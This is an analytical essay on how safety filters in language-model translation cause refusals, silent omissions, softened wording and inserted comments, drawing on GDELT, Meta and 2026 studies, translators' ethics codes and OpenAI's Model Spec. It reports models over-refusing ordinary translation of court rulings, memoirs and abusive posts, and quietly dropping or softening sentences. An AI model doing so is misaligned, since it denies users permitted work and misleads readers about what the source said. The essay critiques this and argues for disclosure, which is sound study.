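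The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, posted the following day, reports that the subjects models most often refused to translate included discrimination, Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's issues, and gay and transgender people. The post argues that a reader of the remaining news would see a "Western utopia" in which few people suffered discrimination or asked for more rights.

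If the pattern is right, safety training meant to protect these groups removed news about how others treat them. This is plausible because reports on discrimination often quote insults, which models can mistake for abuse. But GDELT reports only that refusal rates were "vastly higher" for these subjects, without giving figures. Estimating how far the news was distorted would require the refusal rates for coverage of discrimination (*a*) and for everything else (*b*).

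*More Experiments With LLM Translation* reports one of the GDELT Project's few counts of refusals. Google's PaLM model refused in 6 of 11 attempts to translate the same two paragraphs of a Chinese news story about an incident at a hair salon. This shows that refusals could be frequent and erratic, but a test of one passage can't show whether PaLM refused some subjects more often than others.

These observations are early, and the models are long out of date. Leetaru, the founder of GDELT, published the two posts on values soon after a series of tests of PaLM and ChatGPT. The GDELT Project (2023) was still running those tests in August 2023, so the posts probably date from about September. Newer models refuse less, at least on some tasks, but the changes of tone and the inserted comments may have lasted longer, as Gemma 4's warnings on the Swiss court rulings suggest.

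### Abusive posts that never reach the classifier

Programs sometimes process translations in place of human readers. In *Translate, then Detect*, Meta's researchers used a classifier to score English translations of posts for abuse. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and classifier beat the best original-language classifier that had not been trained on similar posts.

Refusals undermine the method because they remove the posts it is meant to find. When Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate an abusive post, the classifier never received the abusive text. A typical refusal is polite, so a classifier that received it instead would probably rate it harmless. The forum would then look cleaner to a moderator than it was, and the worst posts would be the most likely to go undetected.

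The further training that made Llama refuse less improved detection in 11 of 17 languages, as measured by how reliably the classifier scored abusive posts above harmless ones. Most of these languages have plenty of text on the web, and detection could get worse in languages with little. More posts now reached the classifier, but some translations were evidently not good enough to help it.

The refusal rates are uncertain in some languages. In the sample that people checked, every Thai and German reply that the refusal detector had flagged was a real refusal. Only 40 percent of the flagged replies in Levantine Arabic were, so the true refusal rate there was probably much lower than the measured one. For Ukrainian, the paper reports perfect detector accuracy in its text but 70 percent in its table.

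### Small changes of tone that add up

A slight change of tone is harder to notice than a missing post, and its effects can build up when people keep responding to one another through the same model. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, using rewriting in English, which resembles the paraphrasing that GPT-4o-mini used to soften slurs. They asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving the voice and meaning.

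Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis kept only posts that stayed on the same side of the question after editing, since an author would probably notice a reversal. Even so, the edits mostly shifted opinions in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

The team then modelled what happens when everyone on a network reads everyone else's posts through such an editor. In the simplest version, the editor turns an opinion *x* into

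*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the opinion that it leaves unchanged and *m* is how much of the author's own opinion survives. Each person's next opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight *λ*, and the edited views of the people they follow.

Take invented values of *m* = 0.9, *ν* = 0.8 and *λ* = 0.2, and suppose everyone starts mildly opposed to something, at 0.40. A single edit moves a post only to 0.44. But people respond to the edited posts, write slightly warmer ones, and the model edits those too. Opinion settles where

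*x* = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.08),

which gives 0.51. The final shift is nearly three times as large as the first one, and mild opposition has become very mild support.

This might happen between two communities that read each other only in translation, though a translator has less freedom than an editor who has been asked to improve a post. In the model, people average the opinions they see, but some real people hold their views more firmly when they meet disagreement. Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed edited texts and simulated the effect on opinions, so they did not show that real readers changed their minds.

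### Testing readers directly

GDELT and Meta likewise examined what models produced, not what people understood from it. Oakley's probable mistake about Beauvoir is better evidence of how a reader understood a text, but it concerns one person, and Fallaize had to reconstruct it decades later.

An experiment could measure more directly how a safety filter's omissions affect readers. Researchers could give one group of lawyers the full five-sentence witness statement about the farm, a second group the statement without the sentence about the killing, and a third group the same shortened statement with a note marking the omission. Each lawyer would say what crimes the witness was reporting, how sure they were, and whether anything seemed to be missing.

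The last question matters because a reader can notice a gap without understanding what is missing. A lawyer in the second group might find the story a little abrupt and still record the case as theft. If the second group were as confident about the theft as the first was about the killing, the gap would have misled them without making them cautious. The third group would show whether a note is enough to make lawyers ask for the missing sentence.

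## Faithful translation and the case for refusing

A lawyer who hired a professional to translate the statement about the farm would expect all five sentences in English, and translators' codes of ethics support that expectation. But some researchers, citing one of these codes, argue that language models should refuse more translation requests than they do now.

### What translators mean by fidelity

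The International Federation of Translators (FIT) adopted a charter for the profession, *La Charte du traducteur*, in 1963 and amended it in 1994. Under the charter, a translator has a moral and legal obligation to "render exactly the idea and form of the original". A translator may still have to adapt the wording, rather than translate word for word, so that readers in another country can feel the work's atmosphere and deeper meaning.

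Under the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020), a faithful translation has the same emotional impact as the original, and "nothing is added or omitted". A translator can replace "blind as a bat" with a local idiom that has the same meaning, but should not "clean up" objectionable language. By this standard, "The officer assaulted him, and he died" is a bad translation of the passage about the killing at the farm, because it reports the death but is much less disturbing than the original.

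Courts have the most explicit rules. Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) requires interpreters to convey obscene and crude language as the speaker used it, and "not to tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". The rule covers everything a witness says, so it has no exception for violence. Interpreters speak in the first person, as if they were the witness. They may not correct even obvious mistakes in testimony, and they need the court's permission to explain a difficult term.

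The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT) is the United Nations body that handles the remaining work of the war-crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Its *Code of Ethics for Interpreters and Translators* (2019) requires interpreters to convey vulgar remarks, insults and the speaker's tone of voice. Interpreters and translators may not embellish, omit or edit anything, even obvious lies.

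Together, these codes forbid omission, softening and added comments. Gemma's comment that a Swiss ruling described "a horrific act" would break the Indiana rule against characterising testimony, even if everyone agreed with it. Refusal is different because translators can turn down work.

### Declining a job and altering it

The American Translators Association expects its members to decline assignments beyond their expertise or capacity. Indiana's interpreters must withdraw from a case if they cannot perform well in it, and IRMCT staff must offer to withdraw if they turn out to lack the necessary skill. These grounds all concern competence, and none of the three codes lists disgust at a text or fear of what readers might do with it as a reason to refuse. A freelancer can still decline a job without giving a reason.

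FIT's charter requires translators to refuse to give a text an interpretation of which they do not approve. The clause most naturally concerns how someone translates a text, not whether to accept it, though it looks like a right of conscience. A translator could rely on it to resist a client who wanted a witness to sound more certain than she was.

If a translator declines the farm statement, the lawyer knows there is no translation and can hire someone else. If the translator instead leaves out the sentence about the killing and delivers the other four, the lawyer has a bad translation and doesn't know it. A safety filter that drops the sentence has the same result, even if the provider thinks of the omission as a refusal.

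Indiana Courts warn that an interpreter who withdraws after a case has begun disrupts the proceedings and wastes public money. A model could avoid withdrawing partway through by checking the whole document first and declining it at the outset. That would be honest but often wasteful, since a historian might lose an entire memoir because of one sentence. Translating the rest and marking the omission where the reader can see it would lose much less.

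### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing rests on three premises.

1. Some texts do harm.
2. Translating a harmful text gives it new readers, and so more chances to do harm.
3. Whoever knowingly translates it shares responsibility for the result.

If all three are true, a translator has a reason to refuse such a text, even when the request itself is innocent.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They argue that conscientious people who come across harmful material during ordinary work stop and report it, and that a language model should stop too. Their example is an English text on ways to bully people, which can also do harm in French-speaking communities once a model has translated it into French.

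The researchers tested whether models stop when given harmful text. An uncensored language model wrote questions that invited harmful answers, and they kept 50 in each of ten categories covering harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The same model answered each question five times. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and the researchers used these as the test texts.

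The team combined each text with nine harmless tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3. They then ran the moderation classifier on the replies. The rate for each task is *h*/*t*, where *t* is the number of texts submitted with that task and *h* is the number that led to a harmful reply. The table gives the average rate across the nine models.

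| Task | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2% |
| Summarising | 40.0% |
| Explaining | 35.2% |
| Writing a story | 32.5% |
| Polishing | 31.9% |
| Extending the text | 26.8% |
| Dissemination | 14.5% |
| Style writing | 9.5% |
| Writing on the same topic | 7.1% |

The rates tended to be highest where the reply had to stay close to the user's text. Models also differed a great deal. For translation, the rate was 61.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 95.6 percent for Qwen3. (The prose of the paper gives 79.6 percent, for GPT-3.5, as the highest figure, but its own table contradicts this.)

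### Do translators have a duty to refuse?

Chu and colleagues write that the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts about making weapons. IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* contains no such rule. It does not mention weapons or list any kind of text that members must refuse.

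The nearest clause bars members from practices that "might favor actions" harmful to the public, the law or the profession. Translating a bomb manual for someone who plans to build the bomb would surely break this rule, but translating it for the police would not, because that helps prevent the crime. Whether a translator has broken the rule depends on what the work might lead to, so it cannot be judged from the text alone.

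The mistake affects one of the paper's recommendations. Chu and colleagues suggest that a model could look up translators' professional codes before translating and then follow them. The codes of the American Translators Association and the Indiana Courts would require it not to omit or soften anything.

### The Mehanna case

Chu and colleagues also point out that translators of extremist material can face prosecution. They cite Tarek Mehanna, an American convicted of supporting al-Qaeda. Prosecutors used his translations against him, but the case does not establish that translating such material is a crime.

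In 2004 Mehanna travelled to Yemen with an associate to look for a terrorist training camp, but they did not find one. The next year he began translating Arabic material into English for a website whose members sympathised with al-Qaeda. The prosecution argued that either the trip or the translations could support three of the charges. A fourth charge, conspiracy to kill people abroad, was based only on the trip. The jury convicted him on every count, and the court sentenced him to 210 months in prison.

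The trial judge had told the jurors that promoting al-Qaeda's goals independently did not violate the law on material support. Mehanna's translations could count as a crime only if he had coordinated with al-Qaeda or worked at its direction. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)*, he had done neither. The group, which backed his appeal, says the translated works were a religious text and the subtitles of a publicly available video.

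The jurors did not have to say which ground they accepted, and the appeals court did not settle the matter either. In *United States v. Mehanna*, Selya (2013), writing for the court, upheld the convictions because the evidence about Yemen was enough by itself. On the translations, he wrote, "we have no occasion to examine the factual sufficiency of those activities". Just Security, a national security law website, concluded that the case would not be the important free-speech precedent many had expected.

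Even on the prosecution's theory, Mehanna's guilt depended on his relationship with al-Qaeda, not on how extreme the texts were. An FBI translator might have translated the same video in the same words without committing a crime.

### How much responsibility does a translator share?

The same distinction is useful in ethics. A translator who shares a recruiter's aims and writes subtitles for his audience is helping him recruit. A translator who doesn't share those aims but knows that a customer will use a manual in an attack next week also deserves blame. A translator who works for the prosecutor deserves none, although all three may produce identical text.

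Companies that provide language models are seldom in any of these positions. They usually know little about their users and don't share their aims. But they know that a few of their many users will misuse a translation, and unlike a dictionary publisher, they can check each text automatically. This gives them some responsibility, which increases with how serious the harm is and with the evidence about a particular user.

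But if translators share responsibility for what follows from their work, they also share responsibility for what follows from their omissions. A provider whose filter removes a killing from a witness statement is partly responsible when the lawyer pursues only a theft case. The argument from complicity therefore can't justify refusing whenever there is doubt. It requires comparing the harm of translating with the harm of not translating.

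### A test that counts fidelity as failure

Chu and colleagues did not make that comparison, and their result doesn't mean that models refused 49 percent of the translations. The classifier judged only whether a reply was harmful, so a model could do well by refusing, dropping the worst sentence, softening it or translating it badly. Their example of a translation request is for traditional Chinese, and the classifier may have missed some harmful replies because of the language.

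In some replies, the model declined to translate the original and offered a "more polite version". The team's annotators labeled these replies harmful if the polite version was still harmful. A version they found harmless would presumably have counted as safe, but a professional who delivered it would have broken the rule against cleaning up the original.

A faithful translation of a harmful text is usually harmful too, so it counts as a failure on this test. A model that is reluctant to translate can therefore look safe here but unreliable in other tests. Qwen3 32B had the best record in the Swiss court benchmark, with no refusals or warnings, but Chu and colleagues ranked a different Qwen3 model second worst overall. They found Llama 3 8B the most resistant to harmful texts, while the closely related Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate many court paragraphs and abusive posts in other studies.

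The conflict is clearest in the results by category. Texts with graphic violence led to a harmful reply in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, the most of any of the ten categories, while texts in the hate category led to the fewest, at 0.9. Chu and colleagues conclude that models are poorly protected against graphic violence. But war memoirs and victims' statements also contain graphic violence, and Tekgürler criticised Gemini for withholding such passages.

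Chu and colleagues write that over-refusal does not occur in their work, because all their texts are serious violations that should not appear even in an educational context. They count descriptions of graphic violence among these violations, but Osman's memoir and any judgment in a murder trial are counterexamples. Because every text in the set is supposed to be refused, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Chu and colleagues do accept that over-refusal could occur with milder material, such as an explanation of what a slur means.

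To check whether it mattered that a model wrote the texts, Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model rewrite harmful posts from the forum 4chan and compared the results for 184 pairs. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewritten ones. Neither version of the posts resembles a witness statement or a court file, which is a bigger problem than the use of model-written texts. The team acknowledges that real requests may differ in context and intent, and advises caution about the absolute rates.

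One of their experiments suggests that many models can recognise hateful text when told to look for it. They asked six models to check 94 hateful texts for safety before translating them. The rate of harmful translations fell below 5 percent for five of the models and to 27.7 percent for GPT-3.5. To show that the check is useful, they would also have to test it on harmless texts that contain the same words, such as a complaint in which the victim repeats the insults.

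### When a translation gives someone a new ability

Refusing is easier to justify for texts such as weapon instructions, which can give a reader a dangerous new ability, than for threats or witness statements, which mainly tell the reader what somebody said.

The difference affects how much good a refusal can do. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the people who submit a certain kind of text mean to misuse it. Let *d* be the amount by which a translation raises such a person's chance of causing the harm, *H* the size of the harm and *B* the benefit to an honest user. On average, refusing is better than translating if

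*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

To use invented numbers, if one user in 10,000 means harm and the harm is a million times as large as the benefit, refusing is worthwhile when *d*, the increase in that user's chance of success from having the translation, is more than about one percentage point. Instructions for a weapon might well increase it that much. A witness's account of a beating does not help anyone to beat people, so *d* is practically zero, and refusing would do no good even if many more users had bad intentions.

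*d* depends on how much the translation adds to what the person could already do. Someone who wants a manual in English can often use a dedicated translator instead. Refusals by language models therefore protect less than they seem to, at least in languages that dedicated translators handle well. But this is a weak excuse for translating the most dangerous texts, because every provider could use it, and then nobody would refuse.

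Fidelity also limits the danger. A faithful translator doesn't correct mistakes in the source, so if a recipe in an Arabic text doesn't work, the English translation shouldn't work either. Chu and colleagues worry that a model might expand on harmful material from its own knowledge, which would be a serious risk but would no longer be translation.

Their figures provide little evidence about dangerous instructions. The paper illustrates the problem with a request to translate a guide to building nuclear bombs, but none of its ten categories is devoted to weapons. Only one category, with 225 of the 1,357 texts, is specifically for instructions, and it concerns self-harm. The average rate of 51 percent therefore mostly reflects other kinds of text, for which the case for refusing is weaker.

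Whether to translate threats and propaganda is less clear than whether to translate testimony. A translation can help a man threaten his former wife, but it can also help her understand a threat she has received. Propaganda can persuade new readers without teaching them any skill, so its effect depends on who gets the translation. A historian who reads a translated speech is one more reader and probably won't be persuaded, but posting the same translation on a recruitment site could bring it to thousands of people the author wanted to reach.

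### Translating abuse without adding any

Developers of dedicated translators had worked out a different rule before chatbots became popular. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) describe a translation system that Meta built for 202 languages. They argue that a general-purpose system should be able to translate any text, including toxic (abusive or offensive) language, but should not add toxicity that is absent from the source.

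Added toxicity can come from a mistranslation. In one example, a Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's claw came out in English as a remark about its penis. Toxicity can also appear with no basis in the source, as when a Wolof sentence about biological clocks became one about "self-absorbed idiots". Both errors make a translation less faithful, so preventing them doesn't conflict with translating faithfully.

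Meta's team applied the same principle to the training data. They write that removing every toxic sentence would stop the model from translating such language correctly even for harmless purposes, so they removed only pairs in which one side had at least two more toxic expressions than the other. In most of the lopsided pairs they sampled, one side left out the toxic content altogether, and in some it toned the content down. A model trained on such pairs could learn to add abuse when translating in one direction and, presumably, to remove it in the other.

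With the filtering, the number of added toxic expressions fell from 33 to 22 in translations from English into Samoan, and the overall quality score rose slightly. In translations from English into Venetian, the number of added toxic expressions rose from 14 to 22.

*ReSeTOX* (2023) treats removed toxicity as a significant mistake too when a translation is meant to be faithful to the source text, but its method targets only added toxicity. When the program detects toxic words that the source text does not account for, it adjusts the model and translates again. This sometimes produces the right word but sometimes only deletes the wrong one.

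Meta's later *Omnilingual MT* concludes from tests for added toxicity that translation systems reliably preserve the toxicity of their source texts. Those tests flag only increases, so they can show whether systems add toxicity but not whether they remove it.

Translating toxicity without adding any is a good default for insults, threats and testimony. This principle doesn't settle what to do with dangerous instructions, because Meta's researchers were concerned with offensive words, and a bomb recipe may not contain any.

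### Four hard cases

Suppose a woman reports a rape to the police in a language that no officer at the station can read. The translation should be complete, because the explicit details are evidence of what happened and whether the attacker used force. Replacing "raped" with "assaulted" could change the offence that the police investigate. Her account gives no reader a dangerous ability. Her privacy is a reason to control who sees the statement, not to remove parts of it, and IRMCT's code likewise combines strict confidentiality with a ban on omissions. It also requires translators to tell readers promptly if something external, such as an illegible photocopy, makes a translation incomplete. A safety filter that blocks a sentence is a similar obstacle, so readers should be told about that omission too.

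A moderator deciding whether to remove a recruitment video also needs an accurate translation. The decision may depend on whether the speaker praises fighters or tells viewers to join them, so a softened translation could lead to the wrong decision. Automatic moderation depends on accuracy too. *Translate, then Detect* found that translating posts before classifying them helped more when the translations were better.

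But a recruiter could submit the same video to get English subtitles. A platform that runs its own translation tool for moderators knows who its users are and has no reason to block anything. A public chatbot usually has no such information, but it should still translate the video by default, since researchers, journalists and worried parents have good reasons to ask. It should refuse if the user reveals a plan to recruit people. A request for a more rousing version is a request for new propaganda, so the case for faithful translation no longer applies.

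Bomb instructions in a court file are a harder case, because the translation could help someone build a bomb, but the court still needs it. The prosecution may have to show that the instructions would work, and the defence must be able to dispute this. A summary such as "describes an explosive device" would not be enough for either side. The court should therefore get a full translation, from a sworn translator or from a model run on its own computers, like the models the Swiss court uses, and restrict access to it.

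A public chatbot can't restrict access in this way, and anyone can claim to work for a court. It should therefore withhold the materials, quantities and steps, translate the rest of the file and mark the gaps. This would inconvenience an honest court translator, who has other ways to get the work done. The exception should stay narrow, so the chatbot should still translate a witness's statement that she saw wires and a bag of fertiliser in the defendant's garage, because it contains no instructions.

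Human interpreters can respond to danger without changing the translation. Under the Indiana code, interpreters who learn of a threat of imminent harm should tell an appropriate authority in the court system. They still have to interpret what the witness said.

Sexual content involving a minor needs two rules. A model should fully translate a girl's report that someone assaulted her, or a judgment that sets out what the court found. It should refuse to translate a text that presents a child as an object of sexual desire, even if the translation would give the user no new abilities, because the translation would itself be another piece of abusive material, whatever the user wanted it for. Chu and colleagues kept such material out of their test set for fear of misuse, so their results don't show how well models make this distinction. Gemini failed to make it when it left Tekgürler's test sentence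 untranslated.

The rules conflict when an abuser's messages are evidence. A court may need their exact wording to prove what he intended, but a public service should refuse to reproduce them. Someone the court has authorised to handle the material should then translate the messages. A public service can still translate the rest of the file, including the victim's account, and mark where it has left the messages out.

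## What a model should disclose when it leaves something out

Even when a filter has good reason to withhold a passage, someone should know that it is missing. But the person who relies on a translation is often not the person who asked for it, and may never see a notice given only to the requester.

Suppose a volunteer at an advice centre asks a chatbot to translate a letter from a Romanian worker. The chatbot adds a note below the translation saying that it left out a sentence describing violence. The volunteer copies the translation into the worker's file without the note. A labour inspector who opens the file a month later has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

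Transparency towards the user means telling whoever submits the text what is missing, and transparency towards the reader extends this to anyone who receives only the translation. In a translation pipeline, the "user" is a program, and its only notice of an omission may be a status code.

### One letter in four versions

A full translation of the key passage in this invented letter would read:

> I asked the foreman for my wages on Friday. He held my hand against the hot stove until I stopped asking. On Monday I went back to work.

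A silent omission turns it into a story about late pay:

> I asked the foreman for my wages on Friday. On Monday I went back to work.

A marked omission shows where the missing sentence was:

> I asked the foreman for my wages on Friday. [One sentence of 11 words was not translated. An automatic filter flagged it as violence.] On Monday I went back to work.

The last version is complete, but the model has mixed a comment into it:

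> I asked the foreman for my wages on Friday. He held my hand against the hot stove until I stopped asking, which is a serious crime and should be reported to the police. On Monday I went back to work.

The inspector can't learn about the stove from the marked version, but she has a reason to phone the advice centre. The version with the comment mixed in gives her all the facts, plus an opinion that seems to be the worker's own. She may conclude that he knew he was the victim of a crime and chose not to report it, and the foreman's lawyer could use that against the worker.

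### OpenAI's rule for text that users supply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 says that models should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise or reformat a text that the user provides, even if the result would ordinarily be off limits.

The rule covers "restricted" content, such as private data and detailed instructions for causing harm, and "sensitive" content, such as erotica and gore. It is the only exception for restricted content, which is otherwise prohibited even for historical purposes. A model may therefore translate a dangerous recipe that a historian pastes in, even though it is not allowed to write one out for the historian.

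The user has to include the text itself, not just a title or a link. The model may not fill in missing parts of disallowed content or fix errors in instructions meant for illicit purposes. These limits suit translation quite well, because a faithful translator doesn't fill gaps or fix errors in the source either.

OpenAI justifies the allowance on the grounds that a user who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy, and that many simpler tools can do the same job. The first reason is convincing for spell-checking but weaker for translation, because someone with a manual in a language they can't read doesn't yet have the information in it. The rule therefore seems too permissive for weapon instructions. It gives the right result for letters, memoirs and testimony, though a better reason for allowing their translation is that these texts rarely enable anyone to do harm.

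The allowance does not override OpenAI's other policies. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says an earlier version of the spec forbade models to transform sexual content involving minors, even when the user supplied it. The transformation rule doesn't settle whether a girl's own report of an assault would count as such content.

OpenAI's example of a translation request is a question about where to buy cannabis, which the model should simply translate into German. Few people would object to that. A long letter in which a single sentence breaks a rule would be a harder and more useful example.

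### Where the duty to disclose falls short

The allowance bars models from adding disallowed material, but not from removing it. A translation that omits the sentence about the stove adds nothing to what the worker wrote, so it would satisfy that part of the rule.

The duty to disclose comes from a more general instruction. If a model can't do something it was asked to do, it "should be explicit about this" and then do the rest, or refuse if it can't proceed. The chatbot's remark to the volunteer would meet this requirement, although the inspector never saw the remark.

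OpenAI's examples of partial help work the same way. When a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the model explains that it can't include the exclusion and writes the rest. When a user asks for an explicit love story, the model says it will write a non-graphic one. Only the person who asked sees these notices. That is enough for an advertisement, because its readers don't need to know about an earlier draft, but readers of a translation expect it to match another text.

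OpenAI acknowledges that when a company uses a model through the API, the interface for programmers, the model "has no way of knowing" whether a separate end user exists or what that person sees. It therefore makes sense to assume that someone will read only the translation, and to put the notice where that person will find it.

One of OpenAI's safeguards could create gaps in a translation. When two rules of the highest rank conflict, the model should default to inaction. This is sensible for a single request, but if a pipeline sends a letter one sentence at a time, inaction on one sentence leaves it out of the translated letter.

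These rules mostly don't cover separate filters. OpenAI writes that it may also block requests at the system level, and that the Spec doesn't cover such measures. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* described an earlier version as covering all the reasons for which the company intends its models to refuse. A user can look in the Spec for why a model refused, but a filter may have blocked the passage under a different policy.

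OpenAI commits to explaining the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It encourages companies that use its API to do the same but does not require it. A reader whose translation comes from another company's software therefore has less assurance of getting that explanation than someone using ChatGPT.

### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does. A model that drops a sentence from a letter and presents the rest as the whole letter is not being truthful about what it did.

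The value of care applies more directly to readers. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the new version of the Model Spec with the August 2026 version. It reports that the model should now consider people who appear in its work or rely on the results, as well as the user. These would include the worker who appears in the letter and the inspector who relies on it. The model should also follow the professional norms of the setting, and translators' codes forbid leaving things out. These principles would support telling the inspector about the gap, though this is an interpretation of quite general language.

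KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec, which says that when something is unclear or sensitive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. The section covers memories and other background information, but a user would want to know about a sentence dropped from a translation for much the same reason.

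OpenAI's notes on the revision, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, do not mention the transformation rule and refer to changes in default behaviour without listing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show how a model should handle difficult cases. The cannabis question from 2025 has the same weakness.

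Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI stated in both 2025 and 2026 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their makers' published specifications, reports significant gaps. Norms for translation should therefore be checkable by outsiders, for instance by submitting a text with a known number of sentences and counting the sentences in the translation.

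### Translate in full or say what is missing

A translation service may refuse to translate part of a text, but it should disclose which sentences it left out. Readers assume that a translation is complete unless they are told otherwise, so an undisclosed omission misleads them even if every remaining sentence is accurate.

Disclosing omissions might help people evade the filter. Someone who wants an explosives manual in English could submit it, see which sentences are marked as omitted, and reword them until they pass. But they have the source text, so they could find the gaps anyway by counting sentences. Unmarked omissions mainly mislead people who don't check, most of whom are honest. A provider can still limit repeated attempts with the same text, and it doesn't have to publish the exact score or rule that caused a block.

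A model also can't disclose a loss it has no record of. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation gets too long for the model, the software drops part of it and favours the newest and most relevant information. The user may not know which parts the model still has. If the first pages of a diary are dropped this way, the model may translate the rest with no sign that anything came before.

The duty to disclose has to cover the whole service, including the software around the model. That software can number the sentences before sending them to the model, then compare those numbers with the ones in the translation. This check requires no knowledge of either language.

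### Mark the gap where it falls

A model should mark an omission where it occurs and give the length of the missing passage and the type of reason for leaving it out. A notice at the top of a document can get lost when someone copies a page, and readers can't tell from it which part to distrust. The Russian publisher that blacked out parts of a biography showed where the cuts were and how long they were, so readers could look up the missing words elsewhere.

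When a model leaves out a passage, it should give the passage's length in the source text, because there is no translation to measure. The length helps a reader judge whether to pay for a human translator. Eleven missing words in a letter might be a single insult, while four missing pages in a court file are probably worth the cost.

Giving a reason for an omission can mislead readers if the filter is wrong. Gemini's filter gave a high sexual-content score to the sentence about Osman Agha's trip to the blacksmith. If the translation had omitted the sentence without a marker, a historian would have missed a beating, but a marker reading "[sexual content withheld]" might have led the historian to conclude that Osman Agha's captors had sexually abused him.

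Writing "an automatic filter flagged it as sexual content" instead of just "sexual content" can reduce this risk, because it allows that the filter may be wrong. If the service returned nothing and gave no reason, the marker should give the cause as unknown, since the model may not know the language well enough.

Azure Translator lets customers mask or delete swear words, and services could similarly let customers choose whether to mark or delete withheld passages, with marking as the default. A customer might reasonably choose deletion for a rough draft that nobody else will see. If other people will read the translation, the service should at least add a line at the top giving the number of missing passages, because the customer who picks the setting is often not the reader.

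### Do not soften without notice

If a rule or a safety measure makes a translation milder than its source, the reader should know. A woman deciding whether to go to the police about a threat needs to know how violent it was, and she can't judge that from a softened version. If the service won't translate the threat faithfully, a marked gap is better than a milder version, because she will know that something is missing.

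This norm is harder to apply than the one about gaps. A translator chooses between slightly stronger and slightly weaker words in nearly every sentence, and a notice at each choice would make the translation unreadable.

The norm should therefore cover changes that have a purpose other than accuracy. Choosing "hit" over "beat" is accurate when the original verb is mild, but a model should disclose the choice if it made it because its safety training discourages violent language. Readers see the same English word either way, but the developer can test for the difference by checking whether the model chooses stronger words when the same verb describes something harmless, such as beating a carpet.

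If testing shows a consistent bias, the developer should correct it or warn customers, since the model can't be relied on to detect each case. Softening a translation at a customer's request is fine if the result is labelled, for example as "adapted for schools". OpenAI's love story example follows this principle, because the response includes a notice about the milder version before the story begins.

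### Keep comments outside the text

Everything that looks like the author's words in a translated letter should come from the author, so warnings, corrections and advice should go in a separate message or a labelled note. Only a marker for a missing passage has to interrupt the text. It should be in brackets, with no comment on whether the events were terrible or the author was right.

Sometimes, though, a comment matters more than a translation with nothing added. For example, someone may ask a chatbot to translate a farewell letter that suggests its writer is about to die by suicide. That person may be the writer or a relative who has just found the letter. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life, and recommend immediate help if the danger is imminent.

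A model can keep its comments out of the text and still respond to danger. It should offer support directly to the person in the conversation. A helpline number in the letter would be less useful, because the letter might end up in another country or the number might look like part of what the author wrote.

Translating propaganda without a warning may spread it. When a user asks for an example of propaganda, OpenAI wants the model to frame it critically, but its transformation rule doesn't require this for text that the user supplies. In another case, OpenAI rejects a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State even though the model adds a disclaimer. If a disclaimer can't make a forbidden text acceptable, adding one is a poor reason to alter a translation that the rules already permit. A historian or journalist who wants to explain a false claim can add a footnote under their own name.

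Warnings like those Gemma attached to Swiss court rulings would do less damage as separate notes. A clerk could read the ruling first and ignore the note, or delete the note without editing the ruling.

### Send a signal that software must not discard

A bracketed marker suits human readers but not programs. The author of a source text may also have written something in brackets, such as "[page missing]", and a program could mistake that for a filter's gap. The service should therefore send a status for each piece of text along with the translation. For the worker's letter, the record might look like this:

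| Piece | Status | Words in the source | Cause | English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translated | 5 | None | I asked the foreman for my wages on Friday. |
| 2 | Withheld | 11 | Output filter, violence | None |
| 3 | Translated | 5 | None | On Monday I went back to work. |

The program that joins the pieces should turn the second row into a visible marker, which will stay in the letter if someone copies it into an email without the table. The program should not save the letter as a finished translation while any row lacks English text, unless a person has seen the list of gaps and accepted it.

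Providers already send some signals of this kind, but customers' code ignores them, and no provider can stop a programmer from writing a script that keeps only the text. Some customers also have good technical reasons to object. OpenAI notes that software often needs a model's output in a precise format, and an unexpected sentence in brackets could crash a program or end up in a database of names.

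A separate status field avoids the formatting problem because the text field can stay empty. Programmers may neglect to check the status field, but providers can prevent much of this by changing their own example code and software libraries, which programmers often copy. Tekgürler's script for the Ottoman memoir, for instance, started from one of Google's examples. If the standard example stopped at a withheld sentence, a programmer would have to choose to ignore the omission.

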